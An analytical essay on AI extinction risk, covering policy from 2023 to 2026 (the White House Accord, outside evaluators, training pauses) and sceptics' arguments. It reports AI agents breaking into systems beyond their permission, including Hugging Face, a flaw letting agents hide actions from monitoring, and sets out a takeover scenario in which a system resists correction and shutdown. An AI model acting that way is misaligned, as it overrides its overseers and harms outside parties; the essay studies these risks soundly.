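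Part of Bostrom's argument is about the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. Suppose that advanced synthetic biology, molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) and superintelligence each have a 10% chance of killing everyone. If AI comes last, humanity has to survive all three, and its chance of doing so is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. If AI comes first and goes well, Bostrom expects it to deal with the other two dangers, so the chance is 90%. These percentages are only illustrative, and waiting is safer if hurrying raises the risk from AI above about 27%. Bostrom accepts that people need time to prepare for AI. His argument is much stronger against waiting a thousand years, his own example, than against waiting ten.

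By 2026 Bostrom was making a different argument. Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk* covers an interview with Wired in which he responded to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "If nobody builds it, everyone dies", he said, noting that people have always died. He was asking what would be best for people alive today, and he thought their life expectancy would rise with AI even if AI was quite risky. The interviewer, Steven Levy, objected that no more people would be born after an extinction. Bostrom replied that this concerned him too but that he was looking at a separate question. His calculation leaves out future generations, so it can't settle the matter for anyone who cares about them.

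People who wanted faster development welcomed Bostrom's 2023 remark more warmly than its wording justified. The economist Tyler Cowen linked to the interview with the comment "Nick Bostrom no longer the Antichrist". Mowshowitz records this in *Bostrom Goes Unheard* and points out that Bostrom spent about 80% of the conversation on existential risk. The headline of the Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* said that people who warn of catastrophe were going too far, but the article reports that Bostrom still thought concern was too low. A permanent ban was hypothetical in 2023, but Sanders's 2026 bill would impose one on superintelligence.

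Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, argues in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026) that policymakers are rushing to make rules with little or no evidence behind them. Legislators in Utah and Washington State, for example, want companies that offer AI companions to remind users, in some cases every hour, that they are talking to a machine. Frazier says nobody knows whether this works, and that users may learn to ignore important notices. He wants lawmakers to separate "Powerful AI" from "Boring AI" and to give new rules an expiry date. Most of his examples concern everyday products, so legislators could be doing too much about companion chatbots and still too little about models that might help someone make a biological weapon.

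### Two standards of adequacy

Whether society now does enough about AI risk depends on the standard, and people who argue about it often use different ones. Society meets a comparison standard if it treats AI about as strictly as other hazards with similar stakes. It meets a prevention standard only if the measures in force would stop the harm.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Amodei compares AI with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill large numbers of people if their makers are careless. He wants the United States to regulate AI as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government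 could block the release of a model that failed. He adds that the most powerful systems may soon resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes, and would then need stricter rules.

AI looks heavily regulated compared with office software and almost unregulated compared with plutonium. Under the comparison standard, much of the dispute about AI risk therefore becomes a dispute about what to compare AI with. The standard can also set a low bar, because societies handle some hazards badly. Few countries, for example, were well prepared for a pandemic in 2019.

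The prevention standard is more demanding. Somebody has to detect the danger in time, have the authority to stop the work and be willing to use it. The rules also have to apply to every developer who could cause the same harm. The standard may be met for some harms and not others, since a filter that stops a terrorist getting instructions from a chatbot does nothing about a model that evades its own developer.

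Aviation shows how much the two standards can differ. Aeroplanes still crash, and the public accepts this because investigators study each crash and make later flights safer. Nobody could learn from human extinction in that way. People who think extinction is likely therefore tend to reject the comparison standard altogether, while people who expect AI disasters to resemble other industrial accidents have good reason to accept it.

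### The record since 2023

| Date | Gains | Reversals |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the EU sign a declaration on AI risk; Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes | – |
| January–June 2025 | – | President Trump revokes the Biden administration's order on AI; Vice President JD Vance dismisses safety worries at the Paris summit; Britain and the United States take "safety" out of their institutes' names |
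| September–December 2025 | California enacts SB 53 and New York the RAISE Act | Trump signs an order against state AI laws |
| Early 2026 | Illinois passes SB 315 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause if its safeguards are inadequate |
| July 2026 | More than 1,100 employees of frontier developers sign the "Pacing the Frontier" letter | The EU postpones its duties for high-risk uses of AI |
| August 2026 | The European Commission gains enforcement powers over general-purpose models; OpenAI pauses part of its training | – |
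| 12–25 September 2026 | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier"; Anthropic and OpenAI promise to embed outside evaluators; OpenAI pauses training again | – |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord, as its signatories see it: every major American developer accepts outside audits | White House Accord, as its critics see it: companies go on policing themselves |
| October–November 2026 | Anthropic admits evaluators; OpenAI signs agreements with four assessors | OpenAI gives its assessors less access than its chief executive had promised, on Mowshowitz's account |

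These entries differ greatly in weight. The Bletchley Declaration, which both the United States and China signed, cited the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but imposed no obligations. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vance told delegates that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's closing declaration.

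Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute within days of the Paris summit. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". However, the centre kept the job of evaluating AI abilities that may threaten national security, including those relevant to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical weapons. It now has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, it has a role in the administration's system for testing frontier models before release. The renamings are better evidence of a change in political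 priorities than of an end to the work. It is unclear whether the centre still has the staff and independence to do that work well. The law firm WilmerHale, in its advice to companies, *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), expects the new Congress to ask about both.

The American laws in the table are state laws whose main purpose is disclosure. According to Amodei, whose company supported all three, such laws make developers reveal their safety procedures and tests and report critical safety incidents. Frazier notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, although some start-ups doubt that the exemption protects them. New York's law takes effect only on 1 January 2027. Amodei says such measures "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible".

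The EU has gone further. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand information from the makers of general-purpose models, test the models, fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, and order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. That last power is the closest equivalent anywhere to an aviation regulator's power to ground an aircraft. But the rules apply to models that companies offer in Europe, so they may well not cover a model that a Californian company uses only inside its own laboratory.

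A week before those powers began, the EU postponed other parts of the same law. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, lending and policing, now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The delay is a setback for job applicants rejected by biased programs, but it makes almost no difference to the chance of extinction.

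In December 2025, after Congress had refused to ban states from regulating AI, Trump signed an order aimed at stopping them. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that by March 2026 he was accepting some regulation on subjects that worried voters, such as child safety and electricity prices. In June Amodei welcomed a newer executive order as an incremental move towards a larger government role. He called the general movement of policy encouraging, but "at least a year out of step" with the technology.

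### Calls to slow down

By June 2026 Amodei had decided that the stronger evidence he had been waiting for in January had arrived. He mainly cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to find security flaws had alarmed people who defend banks and power grids. The employees' letter followed in July, though its signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

In his September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating with other countries, the news agency ANI reported. Anthropic immediately committed only to the evaluators, the part it could carry out alone. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

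Seven months earlier, in February, Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer commit to pausing in the absence of adequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Commercial pressure to skip precautions is greatest when a company lacks such a lead. The change and the September essay both assume that a company that slows down alone achieves little. But the change also removed one of the few commitments that would have required a company to make a sacrifice regardless of what its rivals did.

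OpenAI has twice paused training after its agents got into systems they should not have entered. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, the company paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during this second pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws the agents found and cut off internet access. It resumed training on 1 October.

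These pauses are important evidence that the neglect is over, because a company gave up time in a race worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But they were short, and OpenAI decided when to end them. By contrast, after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, American regulators grounded the model for twenty months and decided when it was fit to fly. On 22 October, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a trial review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its safeguards in production, but they had not verified the repairs.

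### Two readings of the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with representatives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. That day he also ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* points out that, for now, the new term refers to exactly the technologies that the law already called AI. The Accord is therefore about frontier models in general, including today's, not only superintelligence in the usual sense.

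*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement in which each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and prevent them from hacking into other systems. An internal team and an independent auditor both check that the controls work. A board committee receives their reports and must make sure that any faults are fixed.

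Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called the accord "a significant positive step", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). He thought several layers of audit should give people more confidence in the technology. Amodei said at the White House that "we can win safely", according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). Supporters can also point to the accord's text, which says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Parliaments often legislate by making compulsory what the better companies already do.

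Critics say the companies are evaluating themselves, and Trump himself praised their "tremendous self-policing", as quoted in ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method, so each company may choose its own. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva republished in October, relays the complaint that this is like asking the biggest banks to protect everyone from a financial crisis. It also quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who asks who will pay the evaluators. Auditors who depend on a company for money have a reason not to offend it, but they would need another source of income to refuse that money.

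Nat Purser works for an institute that wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers. In *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, a December Associated Press report published by WPXI, Purser says oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, because it becomes harder to understand why they act as they do. If so, even an honest audit may miss important problems.

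The two sides mostly agree about what the Accord contains but disagree about whether companies will keep a promise that nobody can enforce. Some early evidence emerged over the following two months.

### October to December 2026

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's and that METR would publish its findings. Under the terms reported in Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, six METR staff members get roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have, except to user data, legal matters and the design of the models. Anthropic can't forbid publication, but it can ask METR to redact information in a few categories agreed beforehand. These terms are much stronger than the Accord's wording requires, but they are voluntary,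 and future management could reverse them.

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. He also argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised on 12 September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. If Mowshowitz is right, the Accord's weaker promise gave OpenAI a way to retreat from that pledge.

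The federal government has so far focused more on organisation than on rules. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026), its task is to coordinate federal efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". TechRadar reports that its work also covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and how companies report breaches, and that it has 120 days, until the beginning of February 2027, to make recommendations. Around the same time the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. That could bring the people who test models closer to decision-makers, or leave the testers less free to report unwelcome results.

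Congress passed no AI safety law before the midterm elections. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, had found in mid-September that time had essentially run out. In November more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and to assess serious AI incidents as they happen. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, also report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act. Her new version would require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, the process that Coxon and Hubinger fear most, and would be the first federal law aimed at it.

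A federal AI law may not get past the president. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, Londono (2026) fears that the new Democratic majorities want heavy-handed rules. He expects the threat of a veto to limit them to something milder. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Ritesh Malik, an investor who spoke to NDTV (2026), thinks sweeping new laws are unlikely before 2029. Purser is more hopeful than she was a year ago, because the public has become more engaged and states are passing their own laws.

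### Which standard the record meets

Societies have taken AI risk seriously enough if the standard is how they treated earlier technologies when those were new. Legislators have often waited for deaths before regulating a new technology, but they acted on warnings about AI within a few years. The treatment of AI also compares well with that of ordinary software.

The response to AI risk falls short when compared with how rich countries treat aeroplanes, drugs and nuclear material today. Amodei writes that a candidate drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline. Some American states require AI developers to disclose their safety procedures, but the government power to block dangerous models that Amodei called for in June did not yet exist in the United States. The EU has such a power over its own market. No international body inspects AI laboratories as the International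 Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants. The developers' own leaders compare the stakes with those of nuclear war, so they can hardly object to this stricter comparison.

By the prevention standard, the measures do better against some harms than others. They may do some good against misuse of today's models, since companies test for dangerous abilities before release and can withhold a model or make it refuse certain requests. They offer less protection against accidents inside a laboratory. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents attacked real organisations during testing, so a rule that only blocked unsafe releases would have applied too late to prevent those attacks.

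The record clearly falls short on the loss of control over a superintelligence. Outside evaluators have become better at detecting problems, as the METR and Redwood review showed, but they can't order a company to stop. OpenAI has shown that it will sometimes stop voluntarily, while Anthropic has made its promise to stop conditional on its lead. The Accord covers six American companies and doesn't bind developers in China. Even a regulator with full powers could approve a superintelligence as safe only if somebody knew how to make one safe, and Hubinger has said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for that. Until someone knows how, the only certain way to prevent the harm is not to build the system, and no law in force requires this.

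## The case that extinction warnings are exaggerated

It matters that no law forbids an uncontrollable superintelligence only if somebody could build one and it could do terrible harm. People who think the extinction warnings exaggerated doubt one or the other. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the case that these sceptics reject. It runs roughly as follows:

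1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so an AI system may pursue a goal that differs from theirs.
2. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to keep running, protect that goal and gather resources.
3. A system that improves its own design may become far more intelligent than people in a short time.
4. When people notice that the goal is wrong and try to change it, the system resists.
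5. A superintelligence would plan, persuade and hack better than people do, so they could not regain control.

A sceptic can answer this argument by refuting any one of its five steps, but the risk that a terrorist could use AI to make a pathogen does not depend on any of them.

### Scepticism with and without reasons

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker objects mainly to the second step. In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who puts the chance of extinction by AI at 20%, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined and wrote an open letter instead. According to an account relayed by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*, Pinker wrote that doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He also admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected companies to release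 products so recklessly.

The usual reply is that the second step requires no desire to dominate. In Stuart Russell's standard example, a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. Whether trained systems behave this way outside thought experiments is an empirical question, so evidence could change minds on either side.

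Two months later, Pinker (2026) returned to the subject in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which begins with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligence covers the prairies with factories and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker points out that 2027, the year the scenario's authors had considered most likely, was about six weeks away. But the killing in the passage he quotes happens in mid-2030, and he acknowledges that the authors' median dates were later than 2027, so an uneventful start to 2027 would not refute them.

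Pinker gives his critics a clear argument to answer. *No sacred cows*, a column in The Spectator Australia, instead calls the argument for worrying about such threats "always emotional, never rational". The five steps may be wrong, but they are not emotional, and a critic who assumes from the start that the worry can't be rational has no reason to look for a mistake in them.

### Is there a physical route to extinction?

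Three Montreal academics and a Google vice-president offered a much more careful argument in July 2023. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, grant for the sake of argument that superintelligence is possible. They then ask how it could actually kill everyone:

1. When one species has wiped out another, it has competed with it for resources, hunted or over-consumed it, or changed its environment.
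2. AI doesn't compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and networks, and it can't maintain itself without them.
3. It can't hunt people unless they give it control of weapons of mass destruction.
4. Its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people build and how they power them.
5. So AI acting on its own can't cause human extinction in any of the ways that extinctions have happened before.

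They add that intelligence has not been the decisive factor in past extinctions. In the Late Devonian, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to kill three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants. A superintelligence would presumably see that it needs people as much as people need oxygen-producing plants, and would want to preserve humanity.

The list in the first premise is incomplete, because disease can also destroy species. A fungus has probably wiped out dozens of frog species in the past half-century, and the weapon pessimists mention most often is an engineered pathogen. The example of the plants also supports both sides, since the plants had no intelligence, no malice and no need to compete.

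Richards and colleagues acknowledge that the second premise describes AI as it was in 2023. They accept that a superintelligence might decide to dispose of people if mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories ran without them. In the story *AI 2027*, the machine cooperates with people while it depends on them and kills them when it no longer does. The story is not evidence that this is likely, but it is fully consistent with the dependence argument. AI's need for human labour therefore limits how early an extinction could happen but does not rule one out later.

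The two sides disagree most about how long full automation would take. Richards and colleagues thought that robotics was advancing far more slowly than software and was unlikely to catch up, because software, unlike a factory, can copy itself almost instantly. If they are right, people will have a long warning. Pessimists answer that a superintelligence could design better robots, or persuade people to build what it needs. Richards and colleagues suggested training the public to resist such persuasion, as employers train staff to spot phishing emails. This training is sensible but wouldn't protect everyone, since some staff still click on phishing emails.

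### Would people stop in time?

If AI can become dangerous only after a series of human decisions, people could decide differently. Pinker made this point in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), where his advice about an all-powerful, malevolent computer was "don't build one." Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He assumed that they would then turn the computers off. Richards and colleagues describe each step towards an automated economy, and each decision to give AI control over weapons, as a checkpoint where people can intervene.

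Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument in three premises. First, a dangerous superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints. Second, these include people building it, handing it resources and weapons, and failing to shut it down. Third, people have an opportunity to intervene at every checkpoint. The sceptics conclude that people can prevent the catastrophe. Even if all three premises are true, it doesn't follow that people will prevent it, just as a driver approaching a cliff can brake at any moment but may not. To establish that extinction is unlikely, the sceptics must also show that people will recognise a checkpoint when they reach it and that everyone able to go past it will agree to stop.

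Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. Models have acquired abilities that their developers didn't predict, and researchers still understand little of how the models work inside. Agreement is also difficult when stopping costs money, and no laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023. One co-author works for that institute, but the labs' refusal is documented.

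People who warn of extinction are less convincing about what happens after someone builds a superintelligence. They expect it to hack its way to weapons, copy itself to many places and threaten anyone who tries to turn it off. Much of this rests on Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence, but a definition can't establish that an unauthorised copy would find enough specialised computers to run on, or that the computers' owner wouldn't notice how much electricity it used.

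Events in the summer of 2026 partly answered Schmidt's question. According to Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, OpenAI did not notice that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it, even though those agents were nowhere near superintelligent. But Hugging Face did notice, and OpenAI later paused some of its training. Members of both parties in Congress now support an AI Kill Switch Act. Ted Lieu, who advocates it, says that people "must be able to turn off all AI models and agents", as quoted in CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'*. Schmidt had assumed they could. By 2023 he was himself warning of an existential risk from AI, though from malicious users rather than a machine that escapes.

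### Pascal's wager

Richards and colleagues also object to arguing from the size of the catastrophe. Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God, however unlikely it is that God exists, because hell is infinitely bad. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so his argument would justify spending one's whole life in a monastery. Richards and colleagues think people who treat extinction by AI as a global priority reason the same way. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, and on this view a tiny chance of extinction shouldn't displace laws on cyberattacks, privacy or climate change.

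Few people who warn of extinction need Pascal's appeal to an infinite stake, though relying on it would be a serious mistake. If eight billion lives are at stake, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction amounts to eight expected deaths, and a 10% chance amounts to 800 million. The second figure would justify great effort even though it is finite. The case for concern therefore depends on whether the real chance is closer to Hubinger's 10% or to something like one in a billion, and the comparison with Pascal can't settle that.

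They also use asteroids as an example of a known existential risk on which society rightly spends little. But astronomers can count asteroids and calculate their orbits, so they know the yearly chance of a devastating impact is very low. Nobody has a comparable measurement for AI.

### Are language models a dead end?

Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest honour, the Turing Award, with Hinton and Bengio, has argued for years that language models will not reach human-level intelligence. These models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text, and LeCun thinks most of what people know about the world is never written down. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves have carried roughly 20 megabytes a second, or about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes in total. Companies were then training their largest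 models on around 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes of text, about a fiftieth as much.

His second argument is that a language model's errors compound as its answer gets longer. The model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Let *e* be the chance that any one token takes the answer irretrievably off course. If the errors are independent, an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *e* is one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer stays on course 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer does so less than once in 20,000 times.

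The results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with this second argument. In October OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results from an unreleased model. In *AI #189*, Zvi Mowshowitz counts solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems among them, at an average of three hours of computing per question. Mowshowitz is not neutral, and OpenAI has cautioned that results without machine-checked proofs may contain errors. But if even a tenth of the 90 hold up, errors do not simply accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. The formula fails because models can notice a mistake and go back, so few errors are permanent.

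The argument from vision has held up better. Mathematics suits a system that learns from text and from trial and error, because mathematicians write nearly everything down and a computer can check a proof. Such a system is poorly suited to loading a dishwasher in a strange kitchen. LeCun could also say that the newest systems are no longer pure language models, since companies train them on tasks and give them tools. That would preserve his claim but make it irrelevant to safety, because the danger depends on what companies build, whatever it is called.

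Even if LeCun is right about language models, it doesn't follow that AI poses little danger of extinction. That conclusion also requires that nobody soon finds a better method, and LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that is looking for one. His own confidence rests instead on his belief that designers will be able to give future systems goals and guardrails the systems cannot override. In other words, he thinks the alignment problem can be solved, which is an objection to the first of the five steps. A system could also be dangerous without matching people at everything, for example if it were excellent at hacking but couldn't load a dishwasher.

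In a related objection, Pinker describes intelligence as a set of mechanisms, each good at some problems and bad at others, and denies that anyone can extrapolate it like a single quantity from animals through people to a superintelligence. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that later GPT models are better than earlier ones at practically everything. He cites research in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' scores on any one test, from grammar to software engineering. He also recalls a 2017 spoof paper which argued that no machine could be larger than a person, since some objects are long and thin while others are short and fat, even though a cruise ship is clearly larger.

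Alexander has the stronger argument about the trend. He concedes that progress will level off eventually, but sees no reason why it should do so just below the human level. Benchmark scores do less to answer Pinker's further point that knowledge of the world comes only from observation and experiment. A superintelligence could not work out by thought alone how a new, untested virus behaves in human lungs. If most of the knowledge needed to defeat humanity is of this kind, even a very intelligent machine would have to proceed slowly, and where people might see it.

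### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI will change a great deal but expect it to do so slowly. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare it with electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They argue in stages:

1. A new AI method affects the world only after people have turned it into products, adopted them and reorganised their work around them.
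2. Each stage takes time. American factories needed about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings that they had laid out around a central steam engine.
3. Where mistakes are dangerous, people adopt more slowly still, since regulators, insurers and courts punish failure.
4. Society will therefore have decades in which to discover how AI goes wrong and to adapt.
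5. Harm depends on the power that people hand to AI, and they can limit that power by familiar means such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes.

They want governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand failures and recover from them. They oppose drastic restrictions on who may develop AI, partly because these would leave a few companies in control of it. A model asked to write a persuasive email often can't distinguish marketing from fraud, so they would rather improve email filters than rely on the model to refuse.

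This is the best-developed alternative to the pessimists' account, but its weak point is the move from the third stage to the fourth. Hospitals are slow to adopt AI, but a laboratory can use its newest model the day it finishes training. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, before any customer had adopted them. If AI speeds up the building of its successors, as Amodei says it already does, a dangerous system could emerge inside a company while other organizations were still deciding whether to buy AI. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the attack did limited damage and that OpenAI then repaired its systems, which is how engineers have made other technologies safer, but that answer holds only if the early failures are survivable.

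Swoboda and colleagues examine a similar argument, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. According to this argument, AI threatens humanity only when people are careless, gullible or malicious, and because society already has good reason to restrain such people, it has little need to study machine takeovers as well. They find that the argument depends on this last inference, which has little support. Knowing which kinds of carelessness matter most requires studying how a takeover might happen. And if every conceivable disaster counts as a human failing once someone traces the decisions back far enough, the claim that AI is dangerous only through human failings is true but doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

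*'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026) argues that existing laws, with some modification, can deal with any threat from AI. Lind thinks it is a mistake to regulate AI as one technology because it is a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce, communications and defence: "There is no 'one' AI." He cites in support Lina Khan, the antitrust lawyer who ran the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. Khan did write that AI companies have no exemption from existing law, but she did not claim that existing law is sufficient, and she wrote that governments "can and must pursue any new efforts alongside" enforcement.

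Lind's argument works well for a faulty diagnostic program, where a medical regulator already has the expertise. It works less well for a frontier model, because the same system writes software, discusses virology and runs other agents. Criminal and civil courts mostly act after someone has been harmed, though for an ordinary crime that is often enough to deter the next offender.

### The comparison with past panics

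Lind's headline likens the fear of extinction to the panic over Covid, and many others have compared it with older alarms. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, calls AI the latest in "a series of panics, all of which have proven to be wrong". One of its examples is a magazine that announced an age of famine in 1964, though an age of obesity followed. It also cites writers of the 1970s who thought the Earth, which now has more than eight billion people, could not sustain four billion.

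One of the examples is a poor choice. According to the commentary, a pundit predicted in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people, whereas Covid killed seven million in three years. But seven million counts only officially recorded deaths, and the World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in the first two years. The pundit may have overestimated the toll, but a warning in 2019 of a terrible pandemic was hardly baseless.

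The argument is inductive, so a run of false alarms can be good evidence that the next one is false but can't prove it. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating the chance of something that hasn't happened yet, gives (0 + 1)/(20 + 2), or about 4.5%, after twenty failed predictions of doom. A sceptic would call that figure far too high, because the rule starts by assuming that doom and survival are equally likely. A pessimist would say that AI differs from famine in ways the rule ignores. Both would then be arguing about AI itself rather than the list of past panics.

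Another defect of the list is that nobody would be alive to add a correct prediction of human extinction, so every such prediction on it had to be a failure. This doesn't excuse the failed forecasts of famine or of energy running out, because people would have survived to record those if they had come true.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) treats the resemblance more fairly. It agrees that modern societies predict many more technological apocalypses than occur, and looks for a common cause, but says readers should evaluate each prediction's reasoning separately from the trend. The article finds no popular fear that machines would destroy civilisation during the Industrial Revolution, or even in the age of trains and electric light. This complicates the claim in The Spectator Australia that elite panic has greeted every new technology since the printing press. People did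 worry that railways would drive passengers mad, but counting that sort of fear together with fears of civilisation's destruction makes the series of panics look longer than it is.

In *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, Roger Bate draws another lesson from the pandemic. He argues that governments used worst-case models to justify extreme measures, treated dissent as immoral and rarely admitted mistakes, and he expects them to do the same with AI. He could be right even if the danger is real, since his complaint is about the institutions that would respond to it. His argument is a reason to favor narrow laws with expiry dates, but not to lower estimates of the chance of extinction.

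### Dismissals by politicians and executives

President Trump has dismissed the warnings more bluntly than any other leading politician. On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called on the industry to pace its work, Trump posted about AI six times on Truth Social. "I am the Hoax Buster," he wrote in one post, quoted in Gulf News' *‘I am the hoax buster’*. He called the fear of an AI takeover wilder than the "RUSSIA, RUSSIA, RUSSIA HOAX, or the Global Warming Scam". In another post, quoted in NDTV's *SICK Conspiracy*, he wrote that AI "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX".

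That day Trump also phoned the All-In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles. Kobie (2026) reported in *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on stage call* that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, took the call on stage. According to CBN, Trump told the audience, "The whole thing is a hoax," before adding that "we have to be a little bit careful".

Trump argued against slowing down, saying that America must not lose the race with China and that regulation would drive AI companies into bankruptcy. Both claims could be true even if AI were about to kill everyone. His only argument against that risk was to compare it with other things he calls hoaxes, including climate change, for which the evidence is overwhelming. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, observed that Trump had recast the debate in personal terms. Much of what Trump wrote was about Amodei, whom he accused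 of pretending to be a "perfect little angel".

On 19 September Trump promised that his government would "not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. In the same post, quoted by Lind, he said it would also be "looking for BAD" through the existing courts. He repeated the promise on 29 September, the day he signed the White House Accord. The accord includes safety checks, which would be pointless if every danger were a hoax.

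Huang was already complaining about the warnings in January 2026, when he said on the podcast No Priors that respected people had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative". He argued that frightening people discourages the investment that would make AI safer and more useful. This argument about the warnings' effects would matter if the warnings were false, but it doesn't show that they are.

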